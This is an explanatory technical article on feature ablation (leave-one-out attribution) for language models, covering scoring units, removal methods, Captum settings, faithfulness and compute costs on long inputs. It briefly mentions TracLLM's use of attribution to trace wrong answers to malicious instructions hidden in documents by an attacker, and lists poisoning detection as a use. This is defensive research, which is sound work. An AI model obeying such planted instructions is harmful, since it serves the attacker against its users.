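# Feature ablation on long inputs: how it scores text, why it is slow, and how far its scores can be trusted

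## What is feature ablation, and what must be decided before it is run?

Feature ablation measures how much each part of an input matters to a machine-learning model's output. The analyst removes one part, runs the model again on the rest, and records how much the output changes. A large change means the output depended on that part. Repeating this for every part gives each one a score. The method is usually called occlusion in work on images and often called erasure in work on text.

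Feature ablation is one of several methods of attribution, which means scoring the parts of an input by their contribution to an output. For a language model the input is text, and often a lot of it, such as a stack of retrieved documents, a contract, or a long exchange with a user. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) list several uses for the scores, including crediting sources, finding text that could be cut from the prompt, and detecting some attempts to poison it. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) add that a high-scoring passage can serve as a citation, which helps when the context is too long to read through. They define text as influencing a response if removing it would substantially affect what the model generates. Under that definition, ablation measures influence directly, and faster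 methods estimate what ablation would have found.

Feature ablation is older than large language models. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was recognising the object in a photograph or only its surroundings. They moved a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In one photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball". Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied the same procedure to language in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They erased words from movie reviews and measured the effect on a sentiment classifier. They also erased hidden units and single dimensions of word vectors. "Ablation" can also mean altering a network's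 internal components, as in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), which replaces their outputs with zeros, averages or other values.

### The leave-one-out score

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the model processes the input once and computes, at every position, a probability for each token that could come next. To generate a response, it picks a token, appends it to the input, and repeats the process. The context is the supplied material, such as documents or search results, and the query is the question or instruction that goes with it.

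The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Multiplying many small numbers is awkward, so people use the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. A log-probability of 0 means the response is certain, and lower values mean it is less likely. Finding the log-probability of an existing response doesn't require generating it again, because a single forward pass over the input followed by the response gives the probability of every token in the response.

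Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, give the standard formula. Write Q for the query, C for the context, and R for the response that the model gave when it had all of C. The leave-one-out score of unit i, where a unit is whatever piece of the context the analyst removes as one, is

s_i = log p(R | Q, C) − log p(R | Q, C without unit i)

In practice the procedure runs like this:

1. Give the model the query and the full context, and keep its response R.
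2. Compute the log-probability of R given the full context.
3. Take out one unit, leave everything else in place, and compute the log-probability of the same R.
4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.
5. Put the unit back and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the next one.

Feature ablation takes one evaluation (one run of the model) for the full input and one more for each unit. The response stays fixed throughout, so each score measures how much less likely that response becomes without the unit. The model might well have answered differently without the unit, but the score does not record that new answer.

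Suppose a context has four sentences:

1. The Harbour Museum opened in 1931.
2. The museum closes at six on weekdays.
3. On Fridays it stays open until nine.
4. Tickets cost twelve euros.

The query is "When does the museum close on Friday?" and the model answers "nine". The scores below use invented probabilities and natural logarithms.

| Sentence removed | Probability of "nine" | Log-probability | Score |
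|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | −0.22 | |
| 1 (opening year) | 0.78 | −0.25 | +0.03 |
| 2 (weekday closing time) | 0.90 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| 3 (Friday closing time) | 0.04 | −3.22 | +3.00 |
| 4 (ticket price) | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.00 |

A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so a score of 3.00 means that "nine" was about twenty times as likely with sentence 3 present as without it. Removing sentence 4 did not change the probability of "nine". Sentence 2 has a negative score because it supports a competing answer, "six", so removing it makes "nine" more likely.

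Scores can be concentrated on one unit in real contexts too. Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, twelve short news items and asked what color a ceramic coating turns when heated. Only the seventh item mentions the coating, and removing it lowered the log-probability of the model's answer the most.

Negative scores also occur outside toy examples and can be informative. In *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023) gave a model a few-shot prompt, which contained four labelled example reviews, and asked it to classify an enthusiastic movie review. They scored the examples with Shapley values, which average a unit's contribution over all the orders in which the units could be added. All four scores were negative, meaning that each example made the correct answer, "Positive", less likely. The only example labelled "Positive"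 had the lowest score, −0.28.

The meaning of a negative score depends on which answer the analyst tracks. Li and colleagues tracked the correct label, so a negative score marked a word that misled the classifier. In one negative review that praises a "revelatory" performance, that word scored −0.90, which means that erasing it removed about nine-tenths of the classifier's loss on the review. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the values in its tables fit this reading.) In the leave-one-out formula above, R is the model's own response, which may be wrong. A negative score then marks text that made the response less likely, and if the response was wrong, that text may support the correct answer.

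Some users of feature ablation discard the sign of the scores. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) uses leave-one-out scores to separate answers drawn from the context from answers the model could have given from its training. The procedure sets negative scores to zero, divides each remaining score by their total, and counts a unit as support from the context only if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of units. In the museum example, sentence 3 has over 99% of the total and is the only one to pass the 25% threshold. That result is sensible for this purpose, but it no longer shows that sentence 2 worked against the answer.

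### What counts as one unit

The museum example used sentences as units, but it could have used tokens, words, phrases, paragraphs or whole documents. The scores measure something different for each choice. A word's score is the effect of removing that word while keeping the rest of its sentence, and the scores of the words in a sentence don't necessarily add up to the sentence's score. For AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, the natural unit may not be linguistic. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), the units are the components of the agent's recorded trajectory, and every component before the behavior under study is a candidate.

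Tokens are the smallest units available, but they are often too small to score usefully. A tutorial for Captum, an open-source attribution library, asks a model to complete a prompt about Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, that ends with "His personal interests include". The model's tokenizer can split "Palm" into "_Pal" and "m", and a separate score for "m" is not very informative. Whole words can have the same problem, since "Palm Coast" is the name of one city and removing either word leaves the name of a place that does not exist.

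Larger units are easier to interpret but less precise. A high score for a ten-page document, for example, does not show which sentence was responsible. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2025) describes a system, MExGen, that combines units of different sizes. It uses a grammatical parser to divide the context into paragraphs, sentences, phrases and words. It scores the large units and then splits only the highest-scoring ones, so a single result might contain phrase scores for two sentences and one score each for the others. In a user study with 88 participants, 56% of choices favored this mixed display over plain sentence scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

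Some pieces of text belong together. In the tutorial prompt, "Dave" and "His" refer to the same person, so changing only one produces a strange sentence. Treating the two as a single unit avoids this, but they then share one score, so we cannot tell whether the name or the pronoun mattered more.

The analyst also decides which text is not scored. MExGen lets users exclude punctuation, prompt templates and system prompts, and the leave-one-out formula above never removes the query. This is usually what people want, because they are asking about the documents. But the scores then measure the context's contribution with the instructions held constant, so they can't show whether the response also depends heavily on an instruction.

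### How to take a unit out

A language model needs a definite input, and there are several ways to construct one "without unit i". They differ in how they affect the length of the input and the positions of the tokens after unit i.

| Way of removing the unit | Number of tokens | Positions of later tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the text | Falls by the unit's length | Shift toward the start |
| Put a mask or padding token in place of each token | Unchanged | Unchanged |
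| Put a baseline embedding in place of each token's vector | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Substitute other text | Depends on the substitute | Depends on the substitute |
| Block attention to the unit | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Deletion is the simplest of these methods, and only deletion and substitution work through any interface that accepts text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use deletion in MExGen. Deleting a paragraph near the beginning shifts the position of everything after it, and because language models use token positions, the score includes any effect of that shift. Deletion can also change the tokens where the remaining text is joined, if the tokenizer divides the joined text differently.

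Mask and padding tokens are placeholders. If the analyst inserts as many of them as the unit had tokens, every other token keeps its position. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the network. A baseline embedding replaces that list with a neutral one, such as all zeros or an average. Using one requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have.

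When a feature is replaced with other text instead of being removed, its score measures its effect relative to the replacement. The Captum tutorial replaces "Palm Coast" with "Seattle" and finds that "Palm Coast" makes "playing golf" more likely and "hiking" less likely than "Seattle" does. These scores do not show what the model would have done with no city at all, and a different replacement could have reversed their signs. Miglani and colleagues suggest drawing replacements from a distribution, such as one of common first names, so that the result does not depend on one arbitrary alternative.

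A model can also write the substitute. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) describe a method called MExGen in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*. An earlier version of MExGen could replace units with a mask symbol or with text from a language model. In the published version, they report trying BERT, a model trained to fill gaps in sentences, and seeing no measurable benefit over a fixed replacement such as an empty string.

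Blocked attention works inside the network and leaves the text in the input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, tokens exchange information through attention. At each layer, every position computes a weighted average of vectors from earlier positions and uses it to update its own representation. To block a unit, the analyst sets the weights on its tokens to zero and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one, so nothing from the unit reaches the other tokens.

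How closely this matches deletion depends on where the analyst applies the block. Liaw and colleagues apply it in every attention head of every layer and prove that the result is exactly the same as deleting the tokens while keeping the others at their original positions. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions, so if the removed tokens drop out of every weighted average, the other positions go through the same computation as if those tokens had never been in the input. The proof needs at least one position outside the context to remain available, such as the special token that marks the beginning of the input, because otherwise some averages would have no tokens left to include.

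*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation, which blocks attention to the unit only from the token being studied. This is an approximation, because the model's representations of the text between the unit and that token already contain information from the unit. In the museum example, the representation of "it" in sentence 3 presumably includes information about the museum from sentences 1 and 2. Blocking attention to those sentences from the answer token alone would leave that information in place, so the scores could be too small.

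AtMan, a comparison method in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025), belongs to the same family. It manipulates the attention scores before the network turns them into weights, once for each input token. All of these operators give the model input somewhat unlike ordinary text, and they may distort the ablation scores to different degrees.

### Which number to record

The output measure is the single number whose change becomes the score. It is usually the log-probability of the original response, though the plain probability is an alternative. Both rank the units of one context in the same order, because a higher probability always means a higher log-probability.

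The sizes of the scores do change. Sentence 3 in the museum example would score 0.76 by plain probability (from 0.80 down to 0.04). If removing a sentence lowered the probability of a longer answer from 0.02 to 0.001, the ratio would again be twenty and the log-probability score would again be 3.00, but the plain-probability score would be only 0.019. Long responses normally have tiny probabilities because they are products of many factors, so nearly all their scores would look like zero on the plain scale.

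Researchers also differ on whether to add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens or average them. Miglani and colleagues add them, while Monteiro Paes and colleagues average them to normalize for length, as does *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*. Within one response, averaging only divides every score by the same number, so again the ranking stays the same. The choice matters when someone compares scores across responses or sets a fixed threshold. For example, if removing a sentence from the context lowers the log-probability of a single figure in a 300-token summary by 3 and affects nothing else, the summed score is 3 and the averaged score is 0.01. When only the figure matters, it makes more sense to score that span alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow for this by treating the span as the response and everything before it as the input.

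All of this assumes that the analyst can obtain the probabilities, but many commercial interfaces return only text. Some return probabilities for the few most likely tokens at each position, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues consider insufficient. Removing an important unit may make the tokens of the original response too unlikely to appear among those few.

MExGen's solution is a family of functions that its designers call scalarizers, which turn text into a number. The model generates a new response from the altered input, and the scalarizer measures how similar that response is to the original. In one of their illustrations, the question is where Beyoncé was born and the original response is "She was born and raised in Houston". With one altered context the model produces the same sentence, which scores 1.0. With another it produces "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4, and with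 a third it reports that the answer is not in the context, which scores 0.01. The text-only scalarizers are:

- Sim, the similarity between embeddings of the two responses as wholes;
- BERT, which matches the tokens of the two responses by their embeddings and measures how well they fit;
- BART, the probability that a second language model, given the new response, would produce the original one;
- SUMM, which is nearly the same as BART but uses a summarization model;
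- Log NLI, the odds that one response logically implies the other, as estimated by a model trained to judge such implications.

The text-only scalarizers do not reproduce the log-probability scores very well. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the rankings that different scalarizers gave for a summarization model, using a surrogate model (a simple model fitted to the results of many removals) instead of leave-one-out. The rank correlation between the log-probability version and the text-only versions ranged from 0.43 for BART to 0.58 for BERT and Sim (1 is perfect agreement). With a different model, task and scoring method, the range was 0.44 to 0.47. The text-only scalarizers agreed much better with each other, at 0.68 to 0.95 in the summarization test. Some disagreement with the log-probability scores is to be expected, because a model can become far less confident of a response and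 still produce it word for word, which lowers the log-probability but leaves the text similarity at its maximum.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using log-probabilities wherever they are available, and the correlations seem like a good reason to do so. Someone who has only text can still run an ablation, but the resulting ranking may differ from the one log-probabilities would have given.

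### The same choices in Captum

Captum is a library for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework, and its interface makes each of these decisions a separate setting. According to the documentation in Captum's *Feature Ablation*, the class FeatureAblation takes a model and an input, replaces each feature with a baseline, and returns the difference in output. The two settings that matter most here are these:

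- The feature mask defines the units. It assigns an integer to every element of the input, and elements with the same integer go out together and receive the same score. Without a mask, every single number in the input is its own unit.
- The baselines define the removal. Without instructions to the contrary, the replacement value is zero.

Those defaults make sense for images, where zero is usually a black pixel. They can be misleading for text, because a language model receives text as a list of token numbers, and a zero in that list stands for whichever token has the number 0.

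For this reason Captum has a wrapper, LLMAttribution, which accepts text. The user can supply the text as a TextTokenInput, which makes every token a unit, or as a TextTemplateInput, which makes each slot in a template a unit. The user provides the template, such as "{} lives in {}, {} and is a {}", and the text for each slot. Everything outside the slots stays in place and receives no score. The default baseline for a slot is the empty string, which amounts to deletion, but users can supply their own replacements, such as "Sarah", "Seattle", "WA", "doctor" and "Her" in the tutorial. A mask can group slots so that, for example, city and state change together. Users can also provide several replacements for each slot and average the scores over repeated trials.

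Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* documents the settings for the output measure. The default is log-probability, but the user can choose plain probability instead. The user can also supply the response to score. Otherwise, the model generates one of up to 25 tokens, always taking the most likely next token. This limit is easy to overlook, and anyone who wants to explain a full-page answer has to supply the answer or raise the limit. Captum can feed the response to the model token by token, as in real generation, or all at once, which is faster but can give slightly different numbers.

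Each unit gets a score for its effect on the whole response and, in feature ablation, a score for its effect on each response token. In the tutorial's first example, the input has 18 scored tokens and the response has 15, so the output is a list of 18 numbers and a 15-by-18 grid. The grid can show effects that partly cancel in the list. For example, "Palm Coast" may raise the probability of "golf" and lower that of "hiking" in the same response.

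### Faithful scores and plausible scores

Two analysts who choose different units, removal methods or output measures can get different scores for the same response, so they need a standard for judging those scores. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two standards that earlier work had often treated as one. An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing. Attribution scores are faithful to the extent that they reflect what the output depended on, and plausible to the extent that they match the text a person would have marked as relevant.

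An explanation can be useful to people without being at all faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, but the highlights would not show how the model reached those answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgment, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

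In the MExGen user study, participants compared highlights computed with the BERT scalarizer to highlights computed with log-probabilities, and judged which better explained how the model had generated a summary. They chose BERT by 57% to 35%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues take this as a sign that, in some cases, having access only to the model's output text may be no disadvantage. On Jacovi and Goldberg's account, the result is evidence about plausibility and doesn't show which set of scores was more faithful, because participants could see which words were highlighted but not which words the model had depended on.

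Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree and judged for a given model, task or kind of input. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find some input on which the two diverge. No method can meet a yes-or-no standard, which makes such a standard of little use for choosing between methods. A method might be faithful enough to rely on for the sentiment of movie reviews but not for some question-answering task.

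## Why does the runtime grow with the length of the input?

A longer input usually contains more units, so the model has to run more times, and each run takes longer because there is more text to process. These effects multiply, so if the units stay the same size, doubling the input doubles the number of runs and more than doubles the computation in each one, which makes the total computation more than four times as large.

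### The work in one evaluation

Engineers usually measure computation in floating-point operations, each an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Most of a language model's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by its parameters, the values it learned in training. Each token requires about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass of a model with P parameters over N tokens takes about 2PN operations. Liu and colleagues use this approximation in AttriBoT. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only part of the network, so for them P should count only the parameters each token uses.

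The 2PN estimate leaves out the part of attention in which the model compares tokens with each other, because that work involves no parameters. Suppose the model has L layers and represents each token at each layer by a list of d numbers, where d is called the width. Comparing two tokens means multiplying d pairs of numbers and adding up the results, or about 2d operations. Adding the earlier token's contribution to the weighted average takes another 2d. A token has N/2 earlier tokens on average, so it needs about 2dN operations at each layer. Over all layers and all tokens, this comes to 2LdN², and the full cost is

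operations in one forward pass ≈ 2PN + 2LdN²

This agrees with the per-token formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generation model, derives the attention term in a similar way for training. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a term for computing the probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary, but this term is the same per token at every context length.

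For a model with 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and a width of 4,096, the two terms are equal when

N = P / (Ld) = 8,000,000,000 / (32 × 4,096) ≈ 61,000 tokens

At 16,000 tokens, attention adds about 26% to the 2PN estimate. At 128,000 tokens, the longest input that Llama-3.1-8B accepts, the attention term is about twice as large as the 2PN term.

The crossover point depends on which computations are counted. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online guide *How To Scale Your Model*, puts it at eight times the model's width, or about 33,000 tokens here. Its formula includes comparisons with later tokens, which a language model never uses. Some software computes those comparisons anyway and then discards them, and the lower figure is more accurate for that software. Wider models reach the crossover at longer inputs because their parameter count grows faster than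 their attention cost.

### From one evaluation to a full set of scores

Scoring n units takes n + 1 evaluations. If each unit has u tokens, then n = N/u. Each altered input is slightly shorter than the original, but for a long input the difference is negligible. Multiplying the number of units by the cost of one pass gives

total operations ≈ (2P/u)N² + (2Ld/u)N³

Liu and colleagues derive the exact version of the N² term by counting n passes, each over the n − 1 remaining units, for a total of 2Pun(n − 1) operations. They leave out the evaluation of the unaltered input because the model can record the probability of its response while generating it. Their formula has no attention term, which is reasonable because the contexts in their experiments averaged between 1,200 and 4,200 tokens.

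For short inputs the N² term dominates, and doubling the length multiplies the total by slightly more than four. The factor rises as the N³ term grows in importance. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it is 4.8 when the input goes from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens and 6 from 61,000 to 122,000. At extreme lengths it approaches 8, which is cubic growth. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) describes similar scaling for activation patching, which alters a network's internal components one at a time. When attention dominates, patching M components on an input of S tokens takes work proportional to M·S². If we instead score every token of the input, M equals S and the work is proportional to S³.

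Scoring larger units reduces the work but not how fast it grows with input length. For example, scoring passages of 100 tokens takes about a hundredth of the work of scoring single tokens at any input length, but doubling the input still at least quadruples the work.

The runtime grows much more slowly if the number of units stays fixed, as when an analyst always scores 20 retrieved documents or the same few slots in a prompt template. With 20 documents, the model runs 21 times however long they are, so the runtime grows in proportion to the length at first and nears quadratic growth only when attention dominates the computation. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) gives an example from models that read images. Scoring 50 regions of an image takes 50 evaluations with altered input, plus one with the original, even if the response is 2,000 tokens long. When the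 number of units is fixed, however, the scores become less precise as each unit grows.

### A worked example

Take the same 8-billion-parameter model and an input of 16,000 tokens. One forward pass requires

- 2 × 8 billion × 16,000 = 2.56 × 10¹⁴ operations for the parameters, and
- 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 16,000² = 0.67 × 10¹⁴ operations for attention,

which adds up to 3.23 × 10¹⁴.

How long these operations take depends on the hardware, usually GPUs, which are processors that do many calculations in parallel. According to EleutherAI's *transformer math*, GPT-NeoX achieved 150 trillion operations per second on each A100, a common data-center GPU, or 180 trillion with a faster implementation of attention. These speeds are from training, but they are a reasonable guide to long forward passes too. At 150 trillion operations per second, one pass over the 16,000 tokens takes 2.2 seconds.

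Scoring every token takes 16,001 evaluations, or 5.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which would take one A100 9.6 hours. Dividing the input into 160 passages of 100 tokens reduces this to 161 evaluations and 5.8 minutes. The table also covers an input twice as long and the case of 20 documents that together fill the input.

| What is scored | Evaluations, 16,000 tokens | Operations | Time | Evaluations, 32,000 tokens | Operations | Time | Increase in time |
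|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every token | 16,001 | 5.2 × 10¹⁸ | 9.6 hours | 32,001 | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 46 hours | 4.8 times |
| 100-token passages | 161 | 5.2 × 10¹⁶ | 5.8 minutes | 321 | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | 28 minutes | 4.8 times |
| 20 documents | 21 | 6.8 × 10¹⁵ | 45 seconds | 21 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 109 seconds | 2.4 times |

At 128,000 tokens, scoring the 1,280 passages would take about 15 hours, and scoring every token would take about two months. These times are for a single response from a fairly small model. A 70-billion-parameter model needs almost nine times as many operations for the 2PN term, and it also needs more for attention because it has more layers and is wider.

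The calculation assumes that the model processes every altered input from scratch. In practice, the model can use a key-value cache to reuse some of the computation for altered inputs that begin with the same text.

### How the estimate compares with measured times

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports how long leave-one-out takes on real documents. Its aim was to find the passages that caused a wrong answer after an attacker had hidden malicious instructions in a document. The experiments divided the documents into 100-word passages and ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has the dimensions used above, on a server with four A100s.

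| Dataset | Documents | Average length in words | Leave-one-out time per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMSum | Meeting transcripts | 10,614 | 181.5 seconds |
| MuSiQue | Wikipedia paragraphs | 11,214 | 192.1 seconds |
| NarrativeQA | Stories | 18,409 | 464.4 seconds |

Between MuSiQue and NarrativeQA, the average length grows by a factor of 1.64 and the time by a factor of 2.42. If time is proportional to some power of length, that power is

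log(2.42) / log(1.64) ≈ 1.8

This is much closer to quadratic than to linear growth, but below the 2.2 that the formula predicts at these lengths. Using QMSum instead of MuSiQue as the shorter dataset gives about 1.7.

The formula also gets the absolute times roughly right. It predicts about 220 seconds for MuSiQue, which is 13% too high, and 660 for NarrativeQA, which is about 40% too high. These predictions assume 1.3 tokens per English word and a single A100 running at 150 trillion operations per second. A run that used more than one of the server's GPUs would finish sooner than a single-GPU estimate, so the close match for MuSiQue may be partly luck.

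An exponent calculated from two datasets is only a rough check, because the datasets differ in more than length:

- The average lengths describe all 200 documents in each dataset, but Wang and colleagues used only the first 100.
- The time for each document grows faster than its length, so a few very long documents raise the average time more than they raise the average length.
- Stories, transcripts and encyclopedia paragraphs can differ in how many tokens they have per word.
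- Each evaluation has some fixed overhead, which makes up a larger share of the time for shorter inputs and so lowers the exponent.

In another experiment from the same paper, Wang and colleagues retrieved 50 texts for each question, so leave-one-out needed the same number of evaluations on every dataset. It took 27.1 seconds on HotpotQA, 32.5 on NQ and 18.8 on MS-MARCO. NQ took 1.7 times as long as MS-MARCO, presumably in large part because its texts were longer.

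A better test would time leave-one-out on one text cut to several lengths. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on synthetic contexts of 10,000 to 40,000 words, but they timed Shapley values and their own method rather than leave-one-out.

Their results do, however, separate the effect of the number of evaluations from the effect of the length of each one. One method they compared gives the model a single passage at a time as its entire context. It needs about as many evaluations as leave-one-out, but each input is only about 100 words plus the question and answer. On MuSiQue it took 4.2 seconds, compared to 192.1 for leave-one-out. Most of leave-one-out's runtime therefore comes from processing nearly the whole document again for every passage.

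### Running several evaluations at once

The evaluations in feature ablation don't depend on each other, so a GPU can process several altered inputs in one batch. In Captum, the setting perturbations_per_eval controls how many go into each call to the model, and it defaults to 1. In Captum's source code, FeatureAblation first evaluates the unaltered input and then goes through the units in groups of the chosen size. For each group, it makes one copy of the input per unit, alters a different unit in each copy, and runs the model on all the copies in one call.

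With 160 passages and a setting of 8, Captum calls the model 20 times for the altered inputs instead of 160. The model still processes 160 altered inputs, so the number of operations doesn't change. Whether the job finishes sooner depends mostly on how busy the GPU already was.

For each call, a GPU must read the model's parameters from its memory, which takes the same time for ten tokens as for ten thousand. Finn, in *Inference Arithmetic*, calculates that on one recent GPU the arithmetic takes longer than the reading once a call contains more than about 295 tokens. Below that number, the GPU spends part of its time waiting for data, so putting more copies in the call adds almost no time. Batching is therefore very effective for short inputs such as movie reviews.

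A 16,000-token input is more than 50 times over that threshold. Schreiber explains in an article for the company Aleph Alpha that once arithmetic is the bottleneck, processing time grows in proportion to batch size. Eight copies of a long input then take about eight times as long as one, so batching them saves the analyst very little time.

Adding GPUs shortens the wait. Captum can split each batch among the available GPUs, and with eight A100s the 9.6-hour job in the worked example would ideally take 1.2 hours. The job would still use 9.6 hours of GPU time in total, so renting GPUs by the hour would cost about the same.

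Batching also takes more memory. For every token, each layer produces two lists of numbers, called a key and a value, that the model uses to compute attention for later tokens. In a standard model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, this comes to 2 × 32 × 4,096 = 262,144 numbers per token, or about half a megabyte at two bytes per number. If the software keeps all of them, one copy of a 16,000-token input needs 8.4 gigabytes. The parameters take another 16 gigabytes, so an A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory can hold at most seven copies, or three at 32,000 tokens. Many recent models need less because groups of attention heads share their keys and values, but memory use still grows in proportion to both input length and batch size.

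Attention could need far more memory than this if the software stored the result of every comparison between tokens. For 16,000 tokens, that would be a grid of 256 million numbers for each attention head in each layer. FlashAttention, a widely used implementation, avoids storing the whole grid by working through it in small blocks and keeping only running totals. How To Scale Your Model points out that this greatly reduces the memory required, but that the number of operations still grows with the square of the input length.

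### Scoring a fixed response or generating a new one

All of these estimates assume that each evaluation takes a single forward pass, which is true only if the response stays fixed. The model can then process the altered input and the original response together, computing all positions at the same time because none depends on later ones. Adding a 300-token response to a 16,000-token input makes it only about 2% longer.

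Generating a new response takes longer because the model must choose each token before it can start on the next. *Local Inference of LLMs on Long Contexts* (Dürrmeier and Lerner, 2026) divides the process into prefill, in which the model reads the whole prompt and produces the first token, and decoding, in which it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, with a full pass through the model for each. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) counts sequential steps the same way, with one pass for the prompt and another for each generated token.

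With a key-value cache, generating tokens takes nearly the same number of operations as reading them. Generating is slower because the GPU has to load all the parameters and the stored keys and values from memory for every new token. Finn estimates that a 69-billion-parameter model needs 36.6 milliseconds to read a prompt of 1,024 tokens and 12.75 milliseconds for each decoding step. Generating three tokens therefore takes slightly longer than reading the whole prompt.

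In the worked example, the parameters and the stored keys and values come to about 24 gigabytes. An A100 reads about 2 terabytes per second from its memory, so each new token takes about 12 milliseconds. The table gives the time for all 161 evaluations, run one after another, with 100-token passages and a 16,000-token input.

| Length of response | Scoring the original response | Generating a new response each time |
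|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 5.9 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 3,000 tokens | 7.1 minutes | 1.8 hours |

The difference is negligible for one-word answers but very large for long reports or chains of reasoning. Batching helps more here than with a fixed response, because each copy adds only one token per decoding step and all the copies share one reading of the parameters. Running seven copies at a time cuts the decoding time in the example by slightly more than half. Each copy has its own keys and values to store and read, which limits any further gain.

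Liu and colleagues report that generating one response took 18 GPU-seconds on HotpotQA, where the contexts averaged about 1,250 tokens and 41 sentences. Generating a new response for each removed sentence would take about 740 GPU-seconds per question, or more than twelve minutes. Their target models had 70 and 72 billion parameters, so the 2PN formula gives only about 1.2 GPU-seconds for a forward pass over the same context, or about 50 for 41 passes, one for each removed sentence.

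Analysts therefore have little reason to regenerate the response if they can obtain log-probabilities, but they must regenerate it if they receive only text. This applies to both MExGen's text-only scalarizers and a version of TracLLM for models such as GPT-4o. In the TracLLM version, Wang and colleagues measure how many word sequences the new response shares with the old one.

Even with a fixed response, Captum defaults to the slower, token-by-token option. Users have to set `forward_in_tokens` to `False` to get the single pass.

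## Can the same scores be computed with less work?

The analyst can store the model's computations on the text before the removed unit and reuse them. This leaves the leave-one-out scores essentially unchanged and saves at most about half of the computation. Other shortcuts save far more, but they only approximate the scores, and each relies on an assumption that does not hold for every input. AttriBoT, which Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, combines four shortcuts, including the reuse of stored computations.

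### Reusing the work on earlier text

Each token takes in information only from earlier tokens, so removing a unit doesn't change how the model processes the text before it. AttriBoT runs the model on the full input once and stores the results in a key-value cache. To score unit i, it loads the cached keys and values for units 1 to i − 1 and runs the model only on the text after unit i.

The saving depends on where the removed unit is, because only the text after it has to be recomputed. On average, half of the text comes before the unit, so with n units of u tokens each, the work falls from 2Pun(n − 1) operations to Pun(n − 1). Liu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 1.6 rather than the predicted 2, and the scores differed very slightly from the exact ones because of rounding.

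The factor of 2 ignores attention, for which caching saves less. The model reprocesses tokens near the end of the input most often, and those tokens take the most attention work because they attend to the most earlier tokens. Averaged over all positions, caching saves only a third of the attention work. For the 8-billion-parameter model in the worked example, the theoretical speed-up is about 1.9 times at 16,000 tokens and 1.6 times at 128,000.

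Caching only helps when two inputs begin with the same text. It works well for leave-one-out, but a method that removes many random units at once usually removes one near the beginning, which leaves little to reuse. Caching has the same limitation when language models serve ordinary requests. *Memory as a cache* (2026) cites a production study in which it could save work on only 8% of requests, and describes a new architecture that can reuse any repeated block of text, whatever surrounds it. With such a model, an analyst should also be able to reuse the work done on the text after the removed unit, but this doesn't help anyone who wants to explain a model with the standard design.

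### Scoring paragraphs before sentences

The next saving is to avoid scoring most of the units at all. For a document of ten paragraphs, AttriBoT's hierarchical attribution could run like this:

1. Remove each paragraph in turn and record the fall in the log-probability of the response.
2. Keep the two paragraphs with the highest scores and join them into a short context.
3. Remove each sentence of the short context in turn and record the fall from the short context's own log-probability.

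The model runs on the nearly full document only ten times, and all the sentence-level runs use a much shorter input.

The assumption is that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, so that a low-scoring paragraph contains no high-scoring sentence. Liu and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The correlation between paragraph scores and summed sentence scores was 0.97. A few very influential paragraphs may account for much of this correlation, since most text in such contexts scores near zero.

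A group's effect is not always the sum of its members' effects. If two sentences in a paragraph give the same fact, removing either one changes little, but removing both makes the answer much less likely. The paragraph then gets a high score and survives step 2, but neither sentence stands out in step 3. If the two copies are in different paragraphs, both paragraphs may score near zero, and AttriBoT may discard them both. (Exact leave-one-out would miss the repeated fact too.)

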